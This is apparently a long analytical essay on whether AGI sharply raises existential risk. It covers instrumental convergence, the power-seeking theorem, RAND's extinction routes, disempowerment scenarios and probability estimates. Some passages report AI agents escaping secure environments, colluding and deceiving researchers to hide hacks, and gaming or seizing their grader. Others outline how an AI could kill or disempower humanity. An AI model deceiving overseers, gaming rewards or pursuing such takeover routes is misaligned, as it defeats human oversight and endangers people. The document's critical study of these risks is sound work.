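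Loss is also an incomplete measure of what AI can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss omits reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code, among other things. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. And if nostalgebraist is right that OpenAI's capability scores have risen at a steady rate since 2024, the sudden fall in loss hasn't yet made its finished models improve any faster.

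Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power to the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less computing power than outsiders supposed. A software loop is more plausible if software already matters this much. But he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports the bottleneck argument. These claims are compatible, since a company can use a lot of compute on experiments to learn how to train its final model with less. Estimating r would also require knowing how much research effort produced the better algorithms.

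Some of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the publicly known methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their runs were tiny by current standards, so the proportions may differ at the frontier. If they hold there, AI that designed better networks but couldn't improve the data would be working on the smaller source of gains.

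### Whether human level is a special point

The growth model begins when AI has taken over all the research, but AI can speed up research well before that. Suppose AI does a share of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their usual speed. If AI does half the work, research goes twice as fast. If it does 90%, research goes ten times as fast, and if it does 99%, a hundred times as fast. On this calculation, the acceleration starts early, but most of it comes at the end, when AI learns to do the last few tasks that still need people. A shortage of computing power would reduce the final speedup.

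AI research is now somewhere early in this rise. Anthropic reports that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Handing over 26% of the work would by itself make research only about 1.35 times as fast, so Cotra's tenfold estimate can be right only if AI also greatly speeds up the work that people still lead. Earlier in the year, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated the speed-up for engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. That estimate covers only the engineering part of research.

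These figures suggest a rise over several years, which companies can miss if they look only for full automation. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before automating all of it. That month, Thomas Kwa of METR published a simple model, listed in METR's *Notes*, which predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. Davidson now expects full automation sooner than he did before seeing Anthropic's evidence.

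The point at which AI no longer needs human researchers could be a threshold even if human-level generality isn't, and the two may not coincide. An AI could meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI and still, like most well-educated adults, be unable to improve a frontier model, while an AI specialized in AI research could improve one without being an AGI. If r is above 1, the steepest rise would follow the automation of research, whether that came before or after AGI. A defender of the threshold reading would therefore do better to place the threshold there than at human-level generality.

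## Whether such systems would seek power and could take it from humanity

Superintelligence would threaten humanity only if it had a reason to take power and the means to do so. The usual argument that it would have a reason combines two ideas that Bostrom named. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal, and the instrumental convergence thesis holds that the same things, including power, are useful for achieving many different goals.

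### Any goal at any level of intelligence

The philosopher Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* illustrates orthogonality with a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips, dance the Macarena or reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. Nothing about intelligence rules out such goals. Bostrom wanted to stop people assuming that AI would share human motives. People resent free-riders and worry about their reputations because they belong to a social species, but an artificial mind need not do either.

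That is a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a forum post, argues that people often treat it as a claim about what is likely, and so overestimate the chance of hostile AI. This criticism seems fair. Somebody could train a guide dog to lead its owner into traffic, but we can't infer from this how often guide dogs do so. Developers don't choose goals at random, and Gallow notes that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than anything else. To show that hostile AI is likely, defenders need MIRI's separate argument that training doesn't reliably produce the goals developers intend.

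Generality adds nothing to this step of the argument, because orthogonality holds for narrow systems too. For example, a programmer could easily write a chess program designed to lose.

### Why power is useful for many goals

Bostrom lists things that almost any agent would find useful, including staying in existence, keeping its present goals, becoming smarter, and acquiring technology and resources. Later writers, such as Carlsmith, added power, a broader category that includes most of the things Bostrom listed.

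The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, gave a recent version of the argument in an interview reported by Ma (2026) in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. In his example, an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide might conclude that the best way to do so is to get rid of people. Hinton thinks a really smart AI would realise that nobody meant this, but he finds that reassuring only if the AI's main concern is people's well-being. He says that at present its main concern is whatever goal it has, and that it might take control from people simply to get things done.

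Thorstad, who also criticised the idea of an intelligence explosion, thinks such arguments run several claims together. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates them:

1. Power would help most agents achieve their goals.
2. Most intelligent agents would pursue power.
3. They would pursue so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The first claim is true almost by definition if power means the ability to get what you want, though *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that even this claim requires Bostrom to explain what it means to promote a goal. The second doesn't follow from the first. A billion dollars would help Gallow pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because it would take time and he might fail. Thorstad would also benefit from more money, but says he wouldn't rob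 a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument for existential risk needs the third claim, and Thorstad thinks its leading defenders haven't established it.

How much power an agent has reason to want depends heavily on the size of its goal. Gallow imagines a superintelligence that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would waste time. Power is much more useful for goals that are large, last for decades or can never be finished. Both narrow and general systems could have such goals, but neither has to. Generality matters here mainly because a system can't seek what its model of the world leaves out, as the Stockfish example showed.

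### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) put part of this reasoning into mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each with a reward. A reward function lists the reward for every state and represents the agent's goal. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that maximizes the agent's reward over time.

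In a simplified version of their main example, an agent in a hallway can let its operators switch it off, enter the room on the left, or enter the room on the right. It can't reverse any of these choices. The agent could end up in one of two places in the left room, in one of three in the right room, or switched off, which makes six possible final states. Suppose each state has a different reward and the agent cares only about where it ends up. There are 720 ways to assign the six rewards to the states, and the agent always heads for the state with the highest reward.

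| Choice | Final states available | Assignments that make it the best choice | Average best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off | 1 | 120 | 0.50 |
| Left room | 2 | 240 | 0.67 |
| Right room | 3 | 360 | 0.75 |

In 600 of the 720 cases, the agent does best by avoiding the off switch. The figures in the last column are based on rewards that are each drawn at random between 0 and 1. In this simple case, they equal what Turner and colleagues call power, which is how well an agent could expect to do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals.

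The theorem covers any environment in which one branch contains a copy of another, so that everything the agent could do in the smaller branch has a counterpart in the larger one. For any reward function, at least as many ways of shuffling its rewards among the states favour the larger branch as favour the smaller. This is because whenever an assignment of rewards makes the smaller branch better, swapping the rewards of its states with those of their counterparts makes the larger branch better. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man. Being caught by a ghost ends the game, so most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive, including many unrelated to the usual score.

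This result gives one reason to think generality could raise the danger, since a system that can do more kinds of things has more options to lose when someone switches it off. If the rooms had 999 final states between them, only one assignment in 1,000 would favour shutdown. But the last column of the table shows that the preference can be mild. An agent gains only 0.25 on average by choosing the right room over shutdown, so if it lost more than that by resisting its operators, it would do better on average to let them switch it off.

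### How far the theorem applies to real systems

Turner and colleagues point out that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal, and that the agents they model, unlike most real ones, can always observe the full state of their environment. They conjecture that agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet understand formally when power-seeking agents would disempower anyone else.

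Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), largely removes the requirement that agents be optimal. It extends the result to "retargetable" decision-makers, whose choice of outcome changes when someone changes their goal. An agent that settled for any state with a good enough reward would still end up in one of the rooms far more often than switched off. The thesis applies this to trained systems, provided they pursue the reward they were trained on.

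Thorstad's objections are harder to answer. A count of reward functions isn't a probability, because training doesn't shuffle rewards at random. If we shuffled the values of an ordinary kind person, we might get someone who enjoyed robbing the elderly and hated helping them, but there are reasons most people aren't like that. Turner and colleagues accept that some reward functions are more likely than others and that designers usually try to choose good ones.

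Thorstad shows that this counting can give strange results by replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If switching off in the hallway example led to ten such states, it would be the best choice in two-thirds of all assignments. So either developers can make AI safe by adding enough harmless states, or the number of states is a poor guide to what an AI will do. This is a strong argument against using the theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't show that an AI would accept being switched off. That depends on the goals training gives it, which the theorem leaves out.

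Gallow also assumes random goals but finds a weaker tendency, largely because he lets the agent care about how it reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. For example, an agent might want to be in a particular room only if it could get there without defying its operators. In a single choice between two actions, random desires of this kind are equally likely to favour either one. Over a series of choices, Gallow finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping the same desires, and having more choices later.

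The bias towards more choices resembles Turner's result, but Gallow argues that it differs from a drive for power or even for survival. For example, the bias favours playing Russian roulette over a safe option that ends the game, if an agent that survives roulette faces the same decision again. Killing off humanity might also leave an agent with fewer choices, since other people's actions often force decisions on us. A choice can also be more likely than each of its alternatives and still be unlikely. Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, although *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require even that.

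*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* partly defends the older view, though it argues that no single measure of power suits every agent. An agent that is happy with most outcomes wants protection against the few bad ones, while one that is hard to please wants the ability to bring about the few it likes. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, would satisfy both. An agent with a good chance of getting something close to that would be tempted to seize it, unless it already had most of what it wanted or the attempt would require giving up too much. According to the paper, instrumental convergence predicts much less in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power and pursuing it is dangerous.

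So an AI's motive to take over depends partly on how capable it is. An AGI about as capable as people would face many of the same deterrents as an ambitious person, while a superintelligence might face hardly any. The motive would therefore be strongest in systems well above human-level generality.

### Whether a general intelligence would question its goals

The two theses may also rely on different meanings of "intelligence". Müller and Cannon argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that the word means general intelligence in the claim that AI could become superintelligent and escape our control, but instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given end, in the orthogonality thesis. If they are right, the conclusion of the standard argument doesn't follow. A machine with general intelligence like ours could presumably ask whether it was worth turning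 the solar system into a calculator, so on that view greater generality might even make AI safer.

Defenders can reply that instrumental intelligence is enough to take over, provided it covers enough fields. Winning a war, designing a virus and persuading a minister all involve finding means to an end. A system might also understand every moral objection to its goal and still pursue it, as a con artist may understand why fraud is wrong. This reply seems to keep the argument logically sound, but it doesn't settle whether AI that learns from human writing tends to pick up human values along with the understanding, which depends on how training works.

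*Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025) challenges the assumption that an AGI would represent the world much as we do. If it didn't, it might not seek the kinds of power that people usually worry about, or any kind familiar to us. The paper also warns that such an AGI could discover new kinds of power that nobody had thought to guard. If the argument is right, an AGI's behaviour would be harder to predict but not clearly less dangerous. The argument probably applies less to today's language models, which learned about the world largely from human writing, than to systems trained in some other way.

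### Why simple models say little about extinction

More mathematics may not resolve these disputes. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They set out a typical argument for it and ask what a model would have to include to test that argument, without taking a position on whether the hypothesis is true. As an analogy, they describe a dispute over whether a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still can't settle that dispute, however rigorous it is.

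For AI, they conclude that an informative model must have at least these features:

- It can't treat harm or happiness as simple labels, because the argument depends on how hard such things are to define.
- The AI must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything in its environment.
- Some outcome must represent human extinction.
- Restrictions on the AI must be able to fail in at least one realistic way, for instance because it does something its designers didn't foresee.

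The hallway example has no people in it and nothing to dismantle, so it can illustrate a preference for keeping options open but can't show that anyone would die. Adding such features makes a model harder to solve. The real world has all of them, and nobody can calculate a provably best strategy for an agent there. Experiments are difficult too, because the most direct test would be to build the dangerous system. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that the risk of extinction, if there is one, might be "invisible to existing scientific methods".

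This conclusion should make both sides more cautious, because theorems about small worlds don't show that AGI would kill us, and the lack of a convincing formal model isn't evidence of safety. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that researchers could split the question into smaller parts and study each with a manageable model. They also stress that their hypothesis concerns unlimited optimisation, which may never be achievable.

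### What AI agents have done so far

In 2023 there was little direct evidence of AI systems seeking power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) drew on published research, a new database of examples and interviews with six AI researchers, none of whom were sceptical about the risk. It found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which a system follows the letter of its instructions but not their purpose. For example, an OpenAI agent in a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles because this earned more points than finishing the race.

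Hadshar found less evidence that AI systems learn goals that match the intended ones in training but diverge from them later. Every example came from a demonstration rather than a system in use. The conceptual arguments that AI systems would seek power were strong, but there were no convincing real-world examples. Hadshar suggested that the systems of the time might not have been capable or goal-directed enough to do so.

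Some language models said they wanted power, but Hadshar gave this little weight because the models might have been imitating their training data. Reassuring answers call for the same caution. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but it doesn't show how an agent would behave if it had the goal and the means.

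Ma reports that by 2026 AI agents had broken out of training environments that were supposed to be secure. Hinton said that the agents in the attack on Hugging Face had instructions to find a way to exploit a software flaw, but that they also worked together and deceived human researchers to hide what they had done. In September OpenAI disclosed new hacks, some of which took place after it had added safeguards.

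An AI agent that takes access it wasn't given may only be overstepping, like an employee who borrows a colleague's password to meet a deadline, or it may be seeking power, like one who collects passwords in case they come in useful. To tell which, we would want to know whether the agent keeps its access once the task is finished, and whether it gathers things that would help with many tasks besides the current one. The attack on Hugging Face looks more like overstepping, since the agents were after information about how OpenAI was grading them.

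Carlsmith defines power-seeking as active efforts to gain and maintain power in ways designers didn't intend, because of problems with a system's objectives. The agents gained access that nobody meant to give them, but it's less clear that they tried to keep it for later. The incidents therefore support the second of Thorstad's three claims on a small scale, since the agents did pursue a kind of power when it was useful, but they provide little support for the third.

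The difference between overstepping and seeking power offers limited reassurance, because instrumental convergence doesn't require an AI to value power for its own sake. MIRI's superintelligence would take over in order to complete some task. If agents overstep whenever it helps with their work, the harm they can do depends on how much the work requires. An agent fixing a bug might need one password, whereas an agent told to make a company as profitable as possible for ten years could find a use for almost anything.

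Persistence, skill at hacking and weak restrictions seem to have mattered more than generality in these cases. A system with little ability outside computing might have done the same.

### Learning to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's work, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. The model might learn to do the work well or to seek high scores, and its behaviour looks the same either way as long as the grader rewards only good work.

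Hadshar describes some tentative signs that the problem could grow as AI improves. In one study, when designers specified the reward badly, more capable agents strayed further from the intended goal than less capable ones, sometimes very suddenly. This evidence is about capability, so it doesn't show whether more general systems would also stray further.

A system that seeks reward, in the form of high scores, doesn't necessarily seek power. While people control the grader, the system has a reason to do what they ask. If it could take control of the grader, it would have a reason to do that instead, and then to stop anyone from taking the grader back. The attack on Hugging Face is consistent with reward-seeking, but one incident isn't enough to establish a motive.

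### Whether AI could kill everyone

Mueller argued that even a system with a strong motive might lack the means, because power doesn't follow from intelligence. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American policy research organisation, examined the most extreme outcome. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat to humanity, then looked for scenarios that would refute it. They reviewed published research and consulted RAND specialists on three possible routes: nuclear war, engineered pathogens and geoengineering (deliberate interference with the climate). Their standard was strict, because extinction means killing even people on remote islands and in isolated settlements.

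**Nuclear war** seemed the least likely of the three to cause extinction. An AI might set off a war by deceiving leaders or interfering with warning systems. But Vermeer and colleagues thought that even if every existing warhead exploded, some people would probably survive the blasts, fallout and cooling of the climate, because humans are so numerous and widespread.

Pathogens could come closer to causing human extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would still leave 800,000 alive, more than enough for humanity to continue. An AI would therefore need to make the disease almost always fatal, spread it to isolated communities, and deal with any survivors.

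Geoengineering could in principle make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to arrange the manufacture of very powerful greenhouse gases on an industrial scale, and continue for long enough without anyone stopping it.

Vermeer and colleagues concluded that causing human extinction would be immensely difficult for an AI, but they couldn't rule it out. They thought it wouldn't happen by accident and would probably take long enough for people to notice and respond. In every scenario, the AI would need to aim to cause extinction, control important physical systems, keep running without human maintenance, and persuade or deceive people well enough to get their help and avoid discovery.

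Generality is not one of the four. The first is a motive, and people might supply the second by connecting AI to factories and weapons. The third requires machines that can mine, build and repair, which goes beyond the cognitive work in most definitions of AGI. A narrow system could be very good at the fourth, persuasion. Generality would help an AI combine all four over several years while people tried to stop it. But for a single step, such as designing a pathogen, a narrow system might be just as dangerous. Carlsmith made this point when he explained why an APS system needn't be an AGI.

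The study has two limits that matter for the AGI premise. It examined dangers that specialists already understand, whereas MIRI expects a superintelligence to find others. A list of known technologies can't rule that out, although nobody can assess a weapon that no one has thought of. The study also requires an AI to aim at extinction, whereas MIRI fears that people would die as a side effect when a superintelligence put land, air and water to other uses. A machine economy that heated the planet as a side effect could kill as many people as deliberate heating would. But the AI would already have to be beyond human control to build such an economy, so in this scenario people would lose power before they died.

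### Taking control without killing everyone

Disempowerment needs less than extinction does. In a coup, a few thousand soldiers can take over a country of millions because most people go on doing their jobs. An AI that wanted control wouldn't have to find every island community. It would have to control or influence the armies, companies and governments that could otherwise stop it. RAND's four requirements change accordingly:

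| Requirement | For extinction | For lasting disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | To kill everyone, or to do something that leaves no room for people | To stop people interfering |
| Control of physical systems | Enough to make and spread something that kills everyone | Enough to defeat or deter resistance |
| Running without human maintenance | Necessary if the AI is to outlast us | Unnecessary while people keep working for it |
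| Persuasion and deception | Needed until nobody can stop it | Useful both before and after it takes over |

The third row makes the biggest difference. Like Tenant in the earlier example, an AI that still depended on human engineers could keep them alive but not free, so it could take control long before robots could run an economy. Refusing to automate the whole economy, a checkpoint that reassures some sceptics, therefore wouldn't rule out such a takeover.

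Keeping control permanently would be harder than seizing it. People working for the AI could sabotage it, as workers have done under many occupying armies. If several companies had systems of similar ability, the other systems and their users could oppose any one that tried to take over. Those systems might instead join it, or fight it in a way that harmed everyone. A single system would have a much better chance if it were far ahead of its rivals, which is more likely if superintelligence arrives suddenly than if many developers approach it at a similar pace.

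Breadth of ability matters more for disempowering humanity than for most routes to extinction. One superhuman skill might be enough to start a pandemic, but holding power over the world would involve strategy, law, engineering, policing and a good understanding of people, all at once and for a very long time.

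## How large the increase in risk is, and compared with what

Arguments that AI could disempower humanity don't establish how likely this is. To get a probability, people usually split the question into steps, estimate the chance of each and multiply. But the claim is that building AGI sharply increases the risk to humanity, so assessing it also requires an estimate of the risk if nobody builds AGI.

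### Carlsmith's six factors

In a well-known 2021 calculation, Carlsmith estimated the chance that each of six claims would hold by 2070, given that the earlier ones did. The claims concern APS systems, which are capable AI systems that plan and are strategically aware. He used this concept in place of AGI.

| Claim | Estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
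| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
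| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The final figure, about 5%, includes the chance that APS systems never become feasible. The AGI premise is about what happens if people build such systems, so we should remove the first factor by dividing by 0.65, which gives about 8%. This is closer to the premise but not an exact match, because an APS system needn't be an AGI, people might decide not to build a feasible system, and the estimate excludes catastrophes after 2070.

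Carlsmith's two lowest estimates, for claims 3 and 5, reduce his overall estimate the most. On claim 3, he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment, unless systems actively deceived their developers. On claim 5, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and far less severe than humanity losing control of the world.

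In May 2022 Joseph Carlsmith raised his overall estimate of the risk to more than 10%. If he still put the chance that building the AI would be feasible at 65%, his estimate of the risk in that case rose to more than 15%.

Carlsmith warned readers not to rely on the exact number. When he tried low and high values for every claim, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. The number of steps can also distort the result, because people hesitate to call any step nearly certain. Somebody who gave each claim a 90% probability would get 53% with six claims but 28% with twelve. Carlsmith tried a version with only three claims and again got about 5%, but he had deliberately kept the two versions consistent, so this was not an independent check.

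He also regards the product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, since a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six claims are false. For example, systems weaker than APS systems might seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His estimate excludes catastrophes in which people misuse AI that does what they want.

Carlsmith doesn't estimate the risk from AI without APS systems, so his figures can't show how many times larger their arrival would make it.

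### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite end and ask what would have to go right. They describe four ways humanity could survive:

- **Technical plateau.** The science is too hard, so nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
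- **Oversight.** Such AI has dangerous goals, but people can reliably detect and disable it.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. To find the risk, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each story has a 50% chance of success, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. They work through several outlooks:

| Outlook | Chance of success for each story, in the order above | Overall risk | Risk if extremely powerful AI arrives |
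|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% | 25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 22% | 30% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 48% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 66% | 81% |

The last column is an addition to their table. It leaves out the two plateaus, just as the 8% figure leaves out Carlsmith's first factor, and it is the better guide to the AGI premise. A moderate optimist's estimate of about 6% depends heavily on the hope that nobody will build the dangerous systems. If somebody does, the optimist should put the risk at 25%.

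Disagreements about each story also compound. The strong optimist thinks each story is nine times as likely to succeed as the pessimist does, and so estimates an overall risk more than 6,000 times lower.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. They point out that even someone who gives the plateaus an 80% chance can keep the risk below 5% only by being at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work. The arithmetic is correct, but it gives people who are already that confident no reason to change their minds. Cappelen and colleagues doubt such confidence because safety would have to last for the few thousand years they consider, and a safeguard that failed on average once in a thousand years would probably fail in that time.

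In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that the 6.25% figure is too low even for someone with no idea whether each story will succeed. The best tool for overseeing AI may be other AI, which helps only if people can align it. If half of the 50% chance that oversight succeeds depends on aligned AI, that chance falls to 25% once alignment has failed, and the risk rises to 9.4%. This isn't a flaw in the method, because the formula already uses the chance of oversight given that alignment has failed, but people can easily overlook that condition and supply a number that is too high.

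Grossi also shows how much the risk estimate depends on survival stories that nobody has thought of. A fifth story with a 50% chance would halve the risk to 3.1%. If that story were four separate ones, each with a 50% chance, the risk would fall to 0.4%. Nobody knows how many such stories exist, so Grossi doubts that anyone can defend a particular number, or even a range.

In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung argues for combining two methods of estimating the risk. Listing the ways humanity could survive tends to overestimate the risk, because people overlook some of them. For instance, many misaligned AIs might each prevent the others from taking over. Listing the ways humanity could be destroyed, as Carlsmith does, tends to underestimate the risk, because people overlook some of those too. The first method therefore gives an upper bound and the second a lower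 bound. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong.

By that test, someone who accepts Carlsmith's revised figure of more than 10% by 2070 would find it hard to accept the moderate optimist's 6.25%, which covers thousands of years. Different definitions might explain part of the conflict. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne don't count a world in which AI holds political control but leaves people considerable personal freedom, whereas permanent disempowerment of that kind would fit Carlsmith's fifth claim. Even without such conflicts, Dung's bounds would be no more reliable than the guesses used to calculate them.

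### Surveys and forecasting tournaments

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

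*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4% for another question in the same survey, which was limited to the next hundred years. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

Under the wording closest to the AGI premise, respondents had to suppose that AI would come to outperform humans at all tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction. But these questions didn't cover the risk if nobody built such AI, so the answers can't show how much risk respondents thought it would add.

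The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Its participants included specialists in particular risks and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events over shorter periods. They made forecasts, tried to persuade one another and revised their answers. The AI specialists' final median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%, about an eighth as high. The institute later brought sceptical and worried forecasters together for a longer discussion and found moderate evidence that neither lack of effort nor misunderstanding of each other's arguments explained their disagreement.

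Both sets of answers are dated, since participants gave them before AI agents could work for hours alone or break into companies. Newer figures come from less suitable groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk* describes a Harvard event where the audience's median answer beforehand was between 40% and 60%, but people who attend a talk on AI and extinction are likely to be worried already. The question was also about AI development that continued unimpeded, a condition the 2023 survey didn't include.

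As of March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave, on average, a 5% chance that humanity would be extinct or nearly extinct by 2100. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) attributes about three percentage points of this to AI. Metaculus scores its users' forecasts, but nobody could score this one if humanity went extinct.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the 2023 survey question. The sample is larger than in most surveys of specialists, but the models were trained on much of the same human writing, including reports of earlier surveys, so their answers may reflect what people have written more than the risk itself.

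### Three researchers in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, wrote on X that he saw a greater than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade (Slashdot, *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'*, 2026). In October Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% (TIME, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026). *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that he wanted to show that basic disagreements about AI would stay unresolved until it was too late to change course, and that he wasn't claiming precision. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a figure of 70% within three years if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown (*Will AI kill us all—or just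 make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026).

These statements are hard to compare because they differ in the periods, outcomes and conditions they cover. Hubinger and Carlsmith both said "more than 10%", but Hubinger was talking about ten years and Carlsmith about nearly fifty. Spread evenly, 10% is about 1% a year over Hubinger's period and about 0.2% a year over Carlsmith's. Hubinger also meant everyone's death, while Carlsmith included disempowerment that people survive. Williams's 70% is equivalent to a risk of about 33% in each of the three years, but it assumes a condition that governments could change. Irving gave no time limit in the passage that people quote.

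### How much the numbers can tell us

*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates by well-known people, ranging from below 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, estimates 20%. Some of them are estimating the chance of extinction, and others the chance of any existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. They also make different assumptions about how AI will develop and how institutions will respond, so the spread overstates how much they disagree.

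Selection affects every group, because people who think AI could kill everyone are more likely to work on AI safety, and people who think the idea absurd are less likely to study it or answer surveys about it. Carlsmith acknowledges that the people he talks to most about the subject are "*heavily* selected for being concerned" about it, and that he can't fully correct for this. General surveys of AI researchers have the opposite problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, and skill at building AI doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting its effects on civilisation.

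Nobody has a record on such questions good enough to let us overlook these problems. A weather forecaster who says there's a 10% chance of rain can check how often it rained on all the days with that forecast. Estimates of whether humanity would survive a transition to superintelligence can't be checked this way, because there won't be many such transitions to count. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers were soon known, and it isn't clear that this skill carries over to a century-long forecast of something unprecedented.

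The estimates show that many people who know the technology well don't consider the danger negligible, and splitting an estimate into factors shows where two people disagree. But the estimates are poor evidence for whether the risk is 3% or 30%, and worse evidence for how much of that risk AGI adds.

### The risks that AGI might remove

The numbers so far cover only catastrophes that AI would cause, but on the net reading of the premise, we also have to count the dangers AGI might remove. The usual starting point is *The Precipice* (2020), where Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at 1 in 6. Unaligned AI was the largest part, at 1 in 10. All natural risks together, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, came to only 1 in 10,000. Most of the remainder came from other human causes, such as engineered pandemics.

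(*The Economics of p(doom)* presents Ord's figures as chances of human extinction by 2100. Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, which is broader, so even careful writers change the question as they pass numbers on.)

Subtracting 1 in 10 from 1 in 6 leaves a risk of about 7% a century from everything except AI. To compare this with the risk from AI, we need to distinguish two kinds of risk. A **state risk** accumulates for as long as a condition lasts, while a **transition risk** arises once, during a change. Islanders who live beneath an active volcano face a state risk. If they sail to a safer island, they face a transition risk, and the crossing may be more dangerous than another year under the volcano but less dangerous than another thousand. Bostrom introduced the distinction in *Superintelligence*, where he called the second kind "step risk", but most people now use Ord's term,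 "transition risk".

Under this distinction, nuclear weapons and asteroids are state risks, and building superintelligence is a transition risk. A superintelligence that shared human values might reduce many state risks at once by preventing wars, stopping engineered diseases and deflecting asteroids.

Suppose, using Ord's figures, that building AGI carries an immediate 10% risk and that other risks would otherwise stay at 7% a century. If a successful AGI removed all or half of those other risks, building it would raise total risk over the first century but lower it over a long enough period.

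| Period | Never build AGI | Build it now, and it removes all other risk | Build it now, and it removes half |
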